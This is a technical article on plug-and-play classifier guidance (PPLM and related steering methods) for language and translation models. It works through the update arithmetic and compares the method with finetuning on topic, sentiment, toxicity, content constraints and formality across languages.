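The right strength also depends on the starting text and the attribute. To steer openings such as "The pizza" towards religion, Dathathri and colleagues had to double or triple the step size. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, 2020) applied the same update to DialoGPT, a dialogue model trained on Reddit conversations, and varied the step size and the number of updates. With small steps and few updates, the replies stayed positive even when the target was negative, and when the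 steps were too large and the updates too many, the replies lost fluency. The range of settings that gave fluent replies with the target sentiment was narrower for negative replies than for positive ones, perhaps because DialoGPT's developers had filtered toxic conversations out of its training data. A developer therefore needs to tune the settings separately for each attribute, and even for positive and negative sentiment.

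If the text starts repeating itself, Dathathri and colleagues recommend a smaller step size, a larger KL weight, a lower fusion exponent or stopping the edits after a set number of tokens.

In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) automated the search for a steering strength in a related method. They had GPT-4o-mini grade the coherence of steered text from 0 to 100, raised the strength whenever the grade passed a threshold and lowered it otherwise. After 12 rounds they kept the largest strength that had passed. They ran a new search for every combination of attributes.

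### A worked example

An edit to a hidden state with only two entries shows the arithmetic. This example leaves out the cache and the soft next token. Take

h = (1.0, 0.5) and w = (0.6, −0.8)

where w holds the weights of a linear formality classifier. The score is w·h = 0.6 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns it into a probability of 0.550 that the text is formal.

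The gradient of log p(formal) is (1 − p)w, or 0.450 × (0.6, −0.8) = (0.270, −0.360). Its length is 0.450, since w has length 1. Dividing the gradient by its length gives (0.6, −0.8), and a step of 0.5 in that direction moves the hidden state to (1.3, 0.1). The program then recomputes the gradient, which is shorter because p has risen, but normalising it gives (0.6, −0.8) again. A second step of 0.5 moves the hidden state to (1.6, −0.3).

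Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "Sie" with output vector (1, 0) and "du" with output vector (0, 1). Their scores are then the two entries of h, and softmax gives these probabilities:

| Stage | Hidden state | p(formal) | Probability of "Sie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.550 | 0.622 |
| After one step | (1.3, 0.1) | 0.668 | 0.769 |
| After two steps | (1.6, −0.3) | 0.769 | 0.870 |
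| After fusion at 0.9 | unchanged | unchanged | 0.853 |

Fusion undoes little of the edit's effect here because the original model already preferred "Sie". Without normalisation, the same two steps would have raised p(formal) only to 0.651.

The edit makes "Sie" more likely because w happens to point roughly from the vector for "du" towards the vector for "Sie". If the classifier's weights were (0.71, 0.71) instead, the same two steps would raise p(formal) from 0.743 to 0.887, but they would add equal amounts to both entries of h and leave the probability of "Sie" at 0.622. The classifier's score would rise without changing what the model writes. The soft next token prevents this failure, because an edit that doesn't change the word probabilities can't raise the score.

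### When the edit is a fixed vector

Both steps in the example went in the same direction, and they would have done so from any starting point. With a linear classifier for two classes, the hidden state affects only the length of the gradient, and normalisation removes that. After m steps the edit is always

m α w / ‖w‖

whatever the sentence is about. In the example it is (0.6, −0.8) every time. A fixed direction that a developer computes in advance and adds to the hidden states is called a steering vector. A program that runs backpropagation at every token to arrive at one is wasting its time.

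This steering vector is related to the mean difference between the two classes' activations. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that if a linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero, its first training step points exactly along the mean difference. At zero weights, the classifier gives every example a probability of one half, so all examples have equal weight in that step. Later steps turn the weights towards the direction that best separates the classes. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection were. The mean difference is therefore a sensible first choice for editing the hidden state directly, and it needs no classifier.

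A linear classifier with more than two classes is a partial exception. If v_k is the row of weights for class k and p_k its probability, the gradient for class a is

∇ log p(a) = Σ p_k (v_a − v_k)

so the edit points away from whichever other classes are currently most probable. PPLM's sentiment classifier had five classes, with 1,025 parameters for each, according to Uber. Even a direct edit with that classifier would vary somewhat from text to text.

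Passing the gradient through the language model makes the edit depend on context to a much greater extent. Suppose, as a simplification, that the classifier's score for the soft next token is the average of a score c(w) for each word. The gradient with respect to the last hidden state is then

Σ p(w) (c(w) − c̄) u(w)

where u(w) is the word's output vector and c̄ is the average score. Words with almost no probability contribute almost nothing. Where the plausible words are "Sie" and "du", the edit points from the vector for "du" to the vector for "Sie". A few words later, where they are "Ihre" and "deine", it points from "deine" to "Ihre". The classifier is the same in both places, and it can be linear. PPLM then sends this gradient further back, through attention layers whose weights also depend on the text.

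The other way to get a context-dependent edit is to use a nonlinear classifier. Oozeer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and applied its gradient to the hidden states, without backpropagating through the language model. They maximised the raw class scores rather than log-probabilities, so the gradient doesn't fade as the classifier becomes confident. A ReLU network is linear wherever the same units are active, so the gradient of its raw scores is constant there, and the edit changes direction only where a unit switches on or off.

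They steered three chat models towards one, two or three conversational tones or debating styles at once and compared the result with averaged steering vectors. A separate classifier on the last layer's activations scored their method higher in every comparison except for a tie on Mistral-7B with three tones at once. The advantage was less clear in the generated text, where a language model judge agreed with that classifier in only ten of the 15 cases with the largest gaps.

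Nonlinearity also allows an edit to stop in the right place. A linear classifier's score rises without limit along w, so its gradient continues to push a hidden state that is already well inside the formal region. A quadratic score such as −(h − 2)² has a peak. Its gradient, −2(h − 2), pushes upward at h = 1 and back down at h = 3. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, work this out for a quadratic classifier whose two classes are normally distributed:

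∇f(x) = Σ₊⁻¹(μ₊ − x) − Σ₋⁻¹(μ₋ − x)

Here x is the hidden state, and μ and Σ are each class's mean and covariance. The first term pulls x towards the mean of the wanted class, and the second pushes it away from the mean of the other. If the covariances are equal, x cancels out and leaves Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), the direction of the best linear classifier. If both covariances are also the identity matrix, this direction is the difference between the means, μ₊ − μ₋. A direct edit that depends on context can therefore help when the formal and informal states differ in covariance, not only in mean.

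A quadratic score has another useful property. Its gradient has the form 2Wx + w, with W a symmetric matrix, so the edited state is

x + α(2Wx + w) = (I + 2αW)x + αw

which is a matrix times x plus a constant. A neighbouring layer of the model already multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, so a developer can merge the edit into that layer's weights once and generate text at normal speed. Zhu and Khalili prove that among smooth scores only those of degree two or lower allow this. The normalisation in PPLM's update would break it, because the length of the gradient also depends on x. On truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, their quadratic edits matched or beat fixed vectors. The merged model is no longer frozen in the strict sense, since its weights have changed, although nobody has trained it further.

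*MetaSteer* (2026) gives the general argument for context-dependent edits, which is that if the model represents a concept differently in different contexts, no single vector can be right for all of them. How much that matters depends on the attribute. A developer can try a fixed vector first, since it takes little compute, and then measure whether a context-dependent edit improves the text.

### The version for translation models

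Liu and Niehues adapted PPLM to NLLB-200, a translation model whose decoder has two sets of keys and values. The self-attention set comes from the German written so far and grows with every token, while the cross-attention set comes from the encoder's output for the English sentence and stays the same size. The program edits both, so it can change what the decoder receives from the source as well as from its own output. For example, the English "you" carries no information about formality, but an edit to its stored values could in principle add some.

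At each token, the classifier estimates the probability p of the wanted form from the average hidden state so far. The program computes the gradient of p with respect to both caches and updates them five times. It then runs the decoder on the latest token with the edited caches, which gives a new hidden state and new word probabilities. Liu and Niehues write the gradient of p, not of log p. It points in the same direction as the gradient of log p but is only p times as long. The edit depends on context because the classifier is nonlinear and because the gradient passes through the decoder.

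In their equations, the classifier scores only the words already written, with no soft next token. This assumes that a change that makes the past words look more formal will also make the next word more formal. The method is simpler than PPLM and saves a pass through the model, but its score is less directly tied to the next word. An edit could raise the score partly by changing features of the hidden states that don't affect word choice.

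Liu and Niehues tried step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 with three or five updates on the English–German training data. They chose five updates with a step size of 0.1 for formality and five with a step size of 0.05 for grammatical gender. They generated translations with beam search rather than random sampling, extending four partial translations in parallel and returning the most probable one.

They left out the KL penalty and fusion because these made the results worse in early experiments. They don't explain why, but a translation model probably needs them less than GPT-2 does, since the source sentence already restricts what it can write. Fusion also weakens the control when the original model strongly prefers the other form. If an edit raises a formal verb's probability from 3% to 50%, fusion at 0.9 lowers it to 41%.

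## Results for topic, sentiment and toxicity

In the original tests on GPT-2 medium, PPLM controlled topic well, but it controlled sentiment well only when combined with reranking. It reduced toxicity on prompts designed to provoke toxic text, but not clearly on ordinary prompts. Dathathri and colleagues found that PPLM did about as well as, or better than, models trained to produce the desired attribute. In later, more direct comparisons, finetuning usually did better than PPLM.

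### Measuring control and fluency

In Dathathri and colleagues' tests, human annotators saw two texts side by side, without knowing which system had produced which, and judged whether one, both or neither had the attribute. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The scores are partly relative, because a mildly positive text looks less positive next to an ecstatic one. PPLM scored 73.7% for sentiment in comparisons with its own weaker versions but 61.1% in comparisons with a different method, so it is safest to compare scores only within one set of comparisons.

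Annotators also rated the fluency of each text from 1 ("not fluent at all") to 5 ("very fluent").

The main automatic measure of fluency is perplexity, which shows how hard a text is for another language model to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability that the other model assigns to a token given the tokens before it. If every token gets a probability of 1/40, the perplexity is 40. Dathathri and colleagues used GPT, the 2018 predecessor of GPT-2, as the other model.

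Lower perplexity usually means more natural text, but text that repeats one word also has low perplexity because it is easy to predict. The researchers therefore also reported the shares of distinct words, word pairs and word triples, which PPLM's repetition filter uses too.

### Steering, reranking or both

Dathathri and colleagues compared GPT-2 unsteered, with reranking, with steering, and with both, to separate the effect of the gradient from that of choosing among candidates. For each version, they generated 420 texts for seven topics, 90 for positive and negative sentiment, and 45 for clickbait, a style they controlled with a third classifier.

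| | Unsteered | Reranked | Steered | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: has the attribute | 11.1% | 15.8% | 46.9% | 51.7% |
| Topic: fluency | 3.60 | 3.68 | 3.39 | 3.52 |
| Topic: perplexity | 39.9 | 38.4 | 43.6 | 44.0 |
| Sentiment: has the attribute | 19.3% | 41.5% | 39.6% | 73.7% |
| Sentiment: fluency | 3.54 | 3.65 | 2.79 | 3.29 |
| Sentiment: perplexity | 42.1 | 44.6 | 41.8 | 46.6 |
| Clickbait: has the attribute | 36.3% | 48.9% | 33.3% | 60.7% |
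| Clickbait: fluency | 3.46 | 3.25 | 2.85 | 2.97 |

Steering quadrupled the share of texts on topic, while reranking added less than five percentage points with or without steering. Steering also lowered fluency by about 0.2 points. With steering and reranking together, the share of texts on topic ranged from 27.2% for the military to 69.4% for politics. Steering hardly changed the variety of the text, with a share of distinct words of 0.37 without it and 0.36 with it.

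The topic test put reranking at a disadvantage because the researchers kept the best three of every ten candidates. If 11.1% of unsteered texts are on topic, ten candidates contain about one such text on average, so even a perfect classifier could get only about 36% of the selected texts on topic. Steering alone reached 46.9%, so it would have beaten perfect reranking of ten candidates.

For sentiment, reranking alone did as well as steering alone (41.5% against 39.6%). The difference is well within the sampling error for 90 texts, which is about five percentage points for each figure. The reranked texts were also much more fluent, scoring 3.65 against 2.79. A developer who could use only one of the two for sentiment would do better with reranking, which also needs no backward passes.

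The average hides a large difference between positive and negative text:

| | Unsteered | Reranked | Steered | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3.7% | 28.1% | 41.5% | 74.8% |
| Negative | 34.8% | 54.8% | 37.8% | 72.6% |

Steering alone raised the share of positive texts elevenfold but barely changed the share of negative ones. Reranking did better for negative sentiment, probably because GPT-2 already produced plenty of negative text to choose from. If 3.7% of texts are positive, a batch of ten contains at least one positive text with probability 1 − 0.963¹⁰, or 31%, so reranking's 28.1% was close to the best possible result for batches of that size. A batch of 100 would contain a positive text 98% of the time, so reranking more candidates might have matched steering. These estimates are rough because they treat the annotators' relative judgements as fixed rates.

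Steering and reranking work best together. Reranking added 22 percentage points to the sentiment score without steering and 34 with it, and it recovered two-thirds of the fluency lost to steering. This is probably because steering produces some strongly positive texts and some broken ones, and the classifier and repetition filter remove many of the broken ones. Running PPLM once per prompt is therefore likely to give results closer to 40% than to 74%.

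For clickbait, steering alone didn't help. The share was 33.3% with steering and 36.3% without it, and fluency fell from 3.46 to 2.85. The small drop in the share could be chance, since there were only 45 texts per version. Steering followed by reranking reached 60.7%, compared with 48.9% for reranking alone, which is some evidence that steered candidates are more useful to choose from even when they are no better on average.

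The sentiment results also show that perplexity can fail to reflect a loss of fluency. Steering reduced the annotators' fluency rating by 0.75 points, but perplexity stayed at about 42. An automatic sentiment classifier trained on a separate set of film reviews was more useful. Its scores for the four versions were 52.2%, 62.2%, 64.4% and 78.8%. The best and worst versions were the same as in the annotators' ratings, though the differences between versions were smaller.

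### The trained models in the original paper

Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with control codes. For sentiment, they used CTRL's code for reviews with a rating of 5.0 or 1.0. Annotators judged that 23 of CTRL's 30 texts (76.7%) had the right sentiment, compared with 21 of PPLM's 30 (70.0%). On the five topics for which CTRL had a matching code, PPLM scored 56.0% and CTRL 50.0%, with almost equal fluency. CTRL's texts had much lower perplexity. On topics it was 24.5, compared with 44.0 for PPLM in the main topic test.

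This is a good result for a method that adds about a thousand parameters per attribute to a model a fifth of CTRL's size. However, each PPLM text was the best of a batch of ten, whereas CTRL generated one text per prompt. CTRL was also trained on far more than sentiment, so the comparison is weak evidence of how PPLM would compare with a model finetuned for one attribute.

The other trained model was a version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had finetuned by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for outputs people prefer. In the main results, 13.3% of its texts were positive, compared with 84.4% of PPLM's. This large gap is weak evidence that PPLM works better than finetuning, for several reasons.

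Dathathri and colleagues took the finetuned model from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where people read excerpts from books and picked the most "positive and happy" of several continuations. In the PPLM test, the model instead had to continue phrases such as "The potato" and "The president of the country". A model that has learned to continue stories cheerfully may do badly on these. The test also doesn't show how well the model would have done after training on PPLM's own labelled reviews.

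The test of the finetuned model covered only positive sentiment, with 45 texts. Their average perplexity was 217, compared with 47 for PPLM, which suggests that something went wrong with at least some of them, although annotators gave them a fluency of 3.31. The automatic classifier rated 77.8% of the texts as positive, about the same as PPLM's result for both sentiments together, but the human score was much lower. It is 13.3% in the paper's main results and exactly twice that, 26.7%, in the detailed results. The lower figure may come from dividing by 90 texts instead of 45, as if the model had also been tested on negative sentiment. PPLM still scores much higher than 26.7%, but the comparison covers only one finetuned model on unfamiliar prompts.

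### Toxicity in the original paper

Dathathri and colleagues tested steering away from toxicity on ten adversarial triggers. These are strings of mostly unrelated words that a search program had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. Four volunteers labelled 50 texts per trigger. With steering, the share of toxic texts fell from 63.6% to 4.6%, and it fell sharply for every trigger.

Three ordinary prompts, each consisting of the name of an ethnic or religious group, gave mixed results:

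| Prompt | Toxic before | Toxic after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 10% | 6% | 0.23 |
| "Jews" | 12% | 4% | 0.07 |
| "Blacks" | 8% | 10% | 0.36 |

None of the changes is statistically significant at the 5% level. With 50 texts per prompt, the rise from 8% to 10% is one extra toxic text, so it doesn't show that steering increased toxicity. But across all three prompts, steering reduced the number of toxic texts only from 15 to 10 out of 150, a much weaker effect than on the triggers.

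The triggers may also be unusually easy to defeat. The search program had tuned them to the unmodified GPT-2, so almost any change to the activations might have weakened them. A comparison with random edits of the same size would show how much of the drop came from the classifier's gradient.

### Toxicity in later tests

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much larger test, built from 100,000 half-sentences found on the web. A model continues each half-sentence 25 times, by up to 20 tokens. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, then estimates the probability that each continuation is toxic. One of the two main measures is the share of half-sentences for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

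By this measure, GPT-2 produced toxic text for 48% of the non-toxic prompts. Further training on about 150,000 of the least toxic web documents cut that to 23%, and PPLM cut it to 17%. For toxic prompts, the figures were 88% for unmodified GPT-2, 59% after further training and 49% with PPLM. These are PPLM's best results in any of the later comparisons.

However, because PPLM was slow, Gehman and colleagues generated only ten continuations per prompt with it, compared with 25 for GPT-2 and the finetuned model, so PPLM had fewer chances to produce something toxic. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2's 48% would fall to 23% with ten continuations, without any steering. The finetuned model's 23% would fall to 10%, which is better than PPLM's 17%. But some prompts are much riskier than others, which makes the correction smaller, so the results don't establish which method was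 better.

PPLM also steered GPT-2 medium, while the finetuned model was GPT-2 small. PPLM drew each token from the ten most likely tokens, whereas the other methods drew from the smallest set with a total probability of 90%. This narrower choice may have lowered PPLM's toxicity further.

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) removed most of these differences. It steered GPT-2 large and used 25 continuations and the same sampling rule for every method, though it tested PPLM on only 1,000 of its 10,000 non-toxic prompts. PPLM reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation only from 52.0% to 51.8%, while perplexity rose from 25 to 33. Further training on non-toxic web text reduced the share to 36.0%, with a perplexity of 31.

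Poor settings may be part of the reason. The researchers tuned the step size and number of updates on only twenty prompts, and chose a step size of 0.20, ten times the published value for toxicity. According to PPLM's repository, the method's settings don't carry over well between versions of the code.

This objection applies less to *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), because Dathathri co-wrote it. They used the same prompts with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. PPLM cut the share of non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation from 44% to 25%. Training a new model only on text scoring 0.05 or lower for toxicity cut it to 17%. The lowest share, 5%, came from a simple form of reranking, in which a separate classifier checked up to four candidates and stopped at the first with a very low toxicity score.

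| Non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Original model | PPLM | Trained on non-toxic text | Reranked, up to four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | 48% | 17% (ten attempts) | 23% | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 52% | 52% | 36% | – |
| Welbl and colleagues | 44% | 25% | 17% | 5% |

In Welbl and colleagues' tests, the gap between PPLM and reranking was even wider on toxic prompts. The original model produced toxic text for 87% of them, PPLM for 76% and reranking for 31%. Adding PPLM to reranking lowered this to 23%, so steering again gave the classifier better candidates. But PPLM made no difference on either kind of prompt when it was added to a model that was trained on filtered data and already used reranking.

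PPLM can therefore reduce toxicity on ordinary prompts, but by much less than the large drop on adversarial triggers suggests. Where researchers gave all methods the same number of attempts, training on cleaner text worked better than PPLM, as did generating a few candidates and checking them.

All these later figures depend on Perspective API, which makes mistakes. Gehman and colleagues agreed with it 80% of the time on 100 texts from GPT-2. Welbl and colleagues found that average human ratings broadly tracked its scores across methods, which supports the large differences in the table. But after strong detoxification, most of the texts it still rated as very likely toxic were false positives, so small differences between low scores mean little. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a newer test of toxicity detectors, describes the API's accuracy as random. The service closes on 31 December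 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Anyone who repeats these experiments after that will need a different classifier and will have to rerun the baselines.

### Sentiment with the same labelled reviews

*DExperts* also contains a close comparison between PPLM and finetuning for sentiment. Liu and colleagues trained PPLM's classifier on a set of labelled film reviews. They finetuned one copy of GPT-2 large on the positive reviews from the same set and another on the negative ones, with nearly 5,000 reviews for each.

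The prompts came from web text, not film reviews. Neutral prompts were those that GPT-2 continued positively about half the time, negative prompts were those it always continued negatively, and positive prompts were those it almost always continued positively. An automatic classifier then measured the share of new continuations that were positive.

| | GPT-2 large | PPLM | Finetuned on reviews | Further trained on web text |
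|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target: positive (higher is better)** | | | | |
| Neutral prompts | 50.0% | 52.7% | 79.8% | 77.2% |
| Negative prompts | 0.0% | 8.7% | 43.8% | 14.2% |
| Perplexity | 29 | 142 | 64 | 31 |
| **Target: negative (lower is better)** | | | | |
| Neutral prompts | 50.0% | 39.1% | 24.3% | 33.3% |
| Positive prompts | 99.1% | 89.7% | 61.7% | 87.4% |
| Perplexity | 29 | 182 | 65 | 33 |

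Finetuning on the reviews gave far more control than PPLM in every case. On neutral prompts, it raised the share of positive text by 30 percentage points, compared with three for PPLM. Finetuning took about three minutes per model on one graphics card. However, the finetuned models tended to turn every subject into a film review, which helps to explain their higher perplexity.

Further training on web text avoided that problem because the prompts came from the same kind of text, and the resulting model's perplexity was close to the original's. But the training used hundreds of thousands of documents, which was more data than PPLM used. The researchers had also selected those documents with the same classifier that later scored the results, which may have given the trained model an advantage.

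PPLM's average perplexity makes its typical text look worse than it was. Liu and colleagues attribute the high average to occasional texts with extremely high perplexity. For example, nine texts with a perplexity of 30 and one with 1,150 average 142. A median would have shown whether most of the texts were fluent.

The researchers also didn't tune PPLM for sentiment. They reused the settings from their toxicity experiments because another search would have taken too much computation. The step size of 0.20 was nearly seven times the published value for sentiment, with the same ten updates per token, so the edits were probably too strong. They didn't rerank PPLM's outputs either, so the fair comparison is with the original result of 39.6% for steering alone, not the 73.7% for steering with reranking.

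Even steering alone did better in the original paper, where it raised the share of positive texts from 3.7% to 41.5%. The two studies used different models, prompts and ways of judging sentiment, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from the settings. Good tuning would probably have improved PPLM's results, especially its fluency, but it would have had to make up 27 percentage points on neutral prompts to match the finetuned model.

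The original paper's suggestion that PPLM can outperform a model finetuned for sentiment therefore isn't supported as a general claim. The best available evidence suggests that finetuning gives better control than PPLM when both use the same labelled data, though it doesn't show how large the gap would be for a well-tuned PPLM. The evidence also doesn't cover PPLM's strongest result, topic control with word lists, because neither *RealToxicityPrompts* nor *DExperts* tested it.

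Some newer comparisons still use PPLM without tuning it. *Don't Let It Fade* (2025) ran it with the original paper's settings. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) also left PPLM's settings unchanged, although it tried a range of strengths for FUDGE, a competing method that reweights the next-token probabilities. A low score for PPLM in these comparisons is weak evidence of how well it would perform after tuning.

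### Control over specific content

Topic, sentiment and toxicity are broad attributes that many different words can express. In *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022) tested narrower ones, using 50,000 restaurant reviews with labels for eight properties, such as the type of food, the price and the customer rating. Given a target such as "food: Japanese", the system had to write a sentence containing the word "Japanese". They sampled 200 targets and generated 50 sentences for each.

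PPLM succeeded 9.9% of the time. GPT-2 finetuned on pairs of targets and sentences succeeded 72.5% of the time with random sampling and 89.9% with beam search. PPLM's text was also the least fluent, according to a language model finetuned to grade it. Instead of GPT-2, PPLM steered a small model that the researchers had trained from scratch on the reviews. But FUDGE used the same small model and succeeded 69.9% of the time, so the small model can't explain most of PPLM's failure.

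Li and colleagues suggest that PPLM's design suits broad attributes rather than precise requirements. This is plausible because the classifier scores an average over all the hidden states, in which one required word makes only a small difference, and PPLM looks only one token ahead. A required word such as "Japanese" has to appear where it fits, whereas a positive tone can build up over a sentence. Li and colleagues didn't try PPLM on their four other classifier-based tasks, which included matching a given sentence structure, because its classifier has no information about word positions.

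Li and colleagues' own system, Diffusion-LM, also follows the gradient of a classifier, and it succeeded 81.2% of the time, so classifier gradients as such were not the problem. Diffusion-LM starts with a random vector for every position in the sentence and gradually turns these into word vectors. At each stage, it moves all the vectors along the gradient, so, unlike PPLM, it can still revise the beginning of a sentence after the end has taken shape.

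This freedom to revise mattered most for grammar. When the target was a complete sentence structure, Diffusion-LM scored 86.0 out of 100 for matching it, compared with 76.4 for the finetuned GPT-2 with beam search. Classifier guidance can therefore beat finetuning on some tasks, but here it did so only with a new kind of language model. Diffusion-LM had 80 million parameters and predicted text less well than an ordinary transformer trained on the same reviews.

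*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) combines the two approaches in a model that plans with a diffusion stage and generates text word by word. A separately trained classifier steers the model without retraining it. For negative sentiment and toxicity, this method achieved a better balance of control and fluency than DExperts, which had outperformed PPLM in 2021.

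## Classifier guidance and finetuning compared on formality and gender in translation

Liu and Niehues compared classifier guidance and finetuning using the same labelled translations and the same model, the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200. Finetuning controlled formality better in every language with labelled data, and by a very large margin in Hindi and Italian. In languages without labelled data, guidance did better in seven of nine comparisons, but neither method got far above chance in Korean. Since then, finetuned models of the same size and prompted large language models have both scored above 90% on the same kind of formality test.

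### The data and the measures

The formality data come from CoCoA-MT (Nădejde, Currey and colleagues, 2022), a set of paired formal and informal translations. The source sentences come from text chats, telephone conversations and simulated customer-support calls. Professional translators wrote the formal version first, then edited it as little as possible to make it informal. They also marked the phrases that express the formality.

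Liu and Niehues trained on German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Italian, and tested on 600 other sentences per language. They left out Japanese because NLLB-200 got fewer than 40% of the formality-marked words right.

A program scores the translations by looking for the marked phrases. It counts a translation as formal if it contains at least one phrase marked in the formal reference and none marked in the informal one, and as informal in the opposite case. It sets aside translations that fit neither. Matched accuracy is the share of the remaining translations that have the requested form. If the request has no effect, the model produces the same translations either way, so its accuracies for formal and informal add up to 100% and average 50%.

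Nădejde and colleagues checked matched accuracy against human labels for two commercial translation systems. The program's formal and informal labels were right about 90% of the time, but it recognised only 64% of the translations that people had labelled formal or informal, so matched accuracy leaves many translations out.

Two other measures track translation quality. BLEU counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a reference, so a wrong pronoun lowers the score. COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings, and formality hardly affects its score. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.16 between COMET and formality accuracy. COMET is therefore useless for measuring control, but better than BLEU for checking whether control damages the rest of the translation.

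Finetuning took only a few dozen updates, at a low learning rate of 0.0001, and produced a separate model for each form. For guidance, Liu and Niehues chose the settings on German data and used them for every language, which matters for some of the results below.

### Languages with labelled data

These are the matched accuracies for each requested form:

| Target language | Requested form | Original model | Guidance | Finetuning |
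|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Formal | 45.6% | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| | Informal | 54.4% | 89.6% | 100.0% |
| Spanish | Formal | 29.7% | 72.9% | 100.0% |
| | Informal | 70.3% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| French | Formal | 76.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| | Informal | 23.2% | 77.2% | 99.3% |
| Hindi | Formal | 96.7% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| | Informal | 3.3% | 30.7% | 99.2% |
| Italian | Formal | 3.2% | 18.7% | 98.6% |
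| | Informal | 96.8% | 99.5% | 99.3% |

Averaged over the two forms, finetuning scored between 98% and 100% in every language. Guidance ranged from 59.1% in Italian to 92.3% in German. Guidance beat finetuning only on informal Italian, where the margin was 0.2 percentage points and the original model already scored 96.8%.

Finetuning also raised COMET in all five languages, by 1.1 points in Italian and 6.2 in Hindi. With guidance, COMET stayed within a point of the original, with statistically significant falls in German, Hindi and Italian and a rise in Spanish. Liu and Niehues attribute finetuning's gains to the training sentences, which resemble the test sentences. Finetuning therefore taught the model to translate that kind of conversation better, but the gains are weak evidence of its effect on other text.

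However, CoCoA-MT's training sentences come only from the chats and telephone conversations, while its test sentences also include the support calls. Finetuned models that score 98% or more on the whole test set can't have failed badly on the support calls.

Finetuning doesn't guarantee near-perfect control, since earlier finetuned models did worse. Nădejde and colleagues trained one model per language pair to produce both formal and informal translations, with a special token in front of the source sentence to select the form. Their models averaged 81.8% on chats and telephone conversations and 72.6% on support calls, but scored 13.4% for informal French on support calls. Liu and Niehues also list an earlier finetuned version of mBART, another multilingual model, which averaged 85.5% in German. Their guided NLLB-200 scored seven points higher than mBART in German but did worse in Spanish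 and Hindi.

### Why guidance failed in Hindi and Italian

By default, NLLB-200 almost never produces informal Hindi or formal Italian. Two commercial systems showed a similar bias. Translators labelled 300 outputs from each system for Nădejde and colleagues, and found that 82% and 88% of the Hindi outputs were formal, while 3% and 5% were informal. In Italian, only 4% and 1% were formal. The bias probably comes from the available training text, as Liu and Niehues suggest for NLLB-200.

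They conclude that guidance works only when the original model isn't absolutely biased towards one form, because guidance can only partly recover a form the model is unfamiliar with. Their numbers fit a slightly different explanation, which appears when we convert the percentages to odds, p/(1 − p). Guidance raised the share of informal Hindi from 3.3% to 30.7%, which multiplied the odds by 13, from 0.034 to 0.443.

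| Requested form | Original model | Guidance | Factor by which the odds rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal Hindi | 3.3% | 30.7% | 13 |
| Formal Italian | 3.2% | 18.7% | 7 |
| Informal French | 23.2% | 77.2% | 11 |
| Formal Spanish | 29.7% | 72.9% | 6 |
| Informal German | 54.4% | 89.6% | 7 |
| Formal German | 45.6% | 95.0% | 23 |

By this rough measure, guidance had about as strong an effect in Hindi and Italian as elsewhere, but the final rates differed because the starting rates did. Multiplying the odds by 13 raises a rate of 50% to 93%, but a rate of 3.3% to only 31%. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, in which the classifier's probabilities multiply the odds that the language model already assigns to each form.

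Getting informal Hindi to 90% would take a factor of more than 260. Larger steps might provide some of that, and the settings were chosen for German, where the original model had no strong preference. But stronger edits would probably reduce quality further, since COMET had already dropped by 0.5 in Hindi and 0.8 in Italian at the existing strength.

The model was probably also familiar with these forms already. A few dozen updates on a few hundred sentences raised informal Hindi from 3.3% to 99.2%, which is hard to explain unless the model could already produce informal Hindi but rarely did. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a newer model, Google's open Gemma-3-27B. In Italian text chats, it used the formal form only 1.4% of the time when nobody specified one. When an instruction named the form, it used the requested one 97.7%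 of the time on average across formal and informal Italian. A model can therefore strongly favour one form and still be fully able to produce the other, and guidance at the strength Liu and Niehues used wasn't enough to overcome that preference.

### New target languages

Labelled data exist for few of the 200 languages that NLLB-200 covers, so Liu and Niehues tested zero-shot transfer, in which the controller translates into a language for which it has seen no labelled examples. They trained controllers on German alone, Spanish alone or all five languages, then used them to translate into Portuguese (close to the training languages), Russian (more distantly related) and Korean (unrelated).

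| New target language | Training language | Guidance | Finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | German | 74.9% | 72.3% |
| | Spanish | 84.5% | 64.3% |
| | All five | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| Russian | German | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| | Spanish | 80.4% | 79.5% |
| | All five | 82.8% | 89.7% |
| Korean | German | 65.8% | 61.0% |
| | Spanish | 65.3% | 55.9% |
| | All five | 64.4% | 57.4% |

Guidance scored higher than finetuning in seven of the nine comparisons, by 0.9 to 20.2 points. It worked almost as well in a new language as in the one its classifier was trained on. With a classifier trained on Spanish, it scored 82.7% in Spanish and 84.5% in Portuguese. Finetuning fell from nearly 100% in the training language to between 56% and 92% in new ones. The guidance result is good evidence that NLLB-200 represents formality similarly across at least some languages, so that a direction learned in one is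 useful in another.

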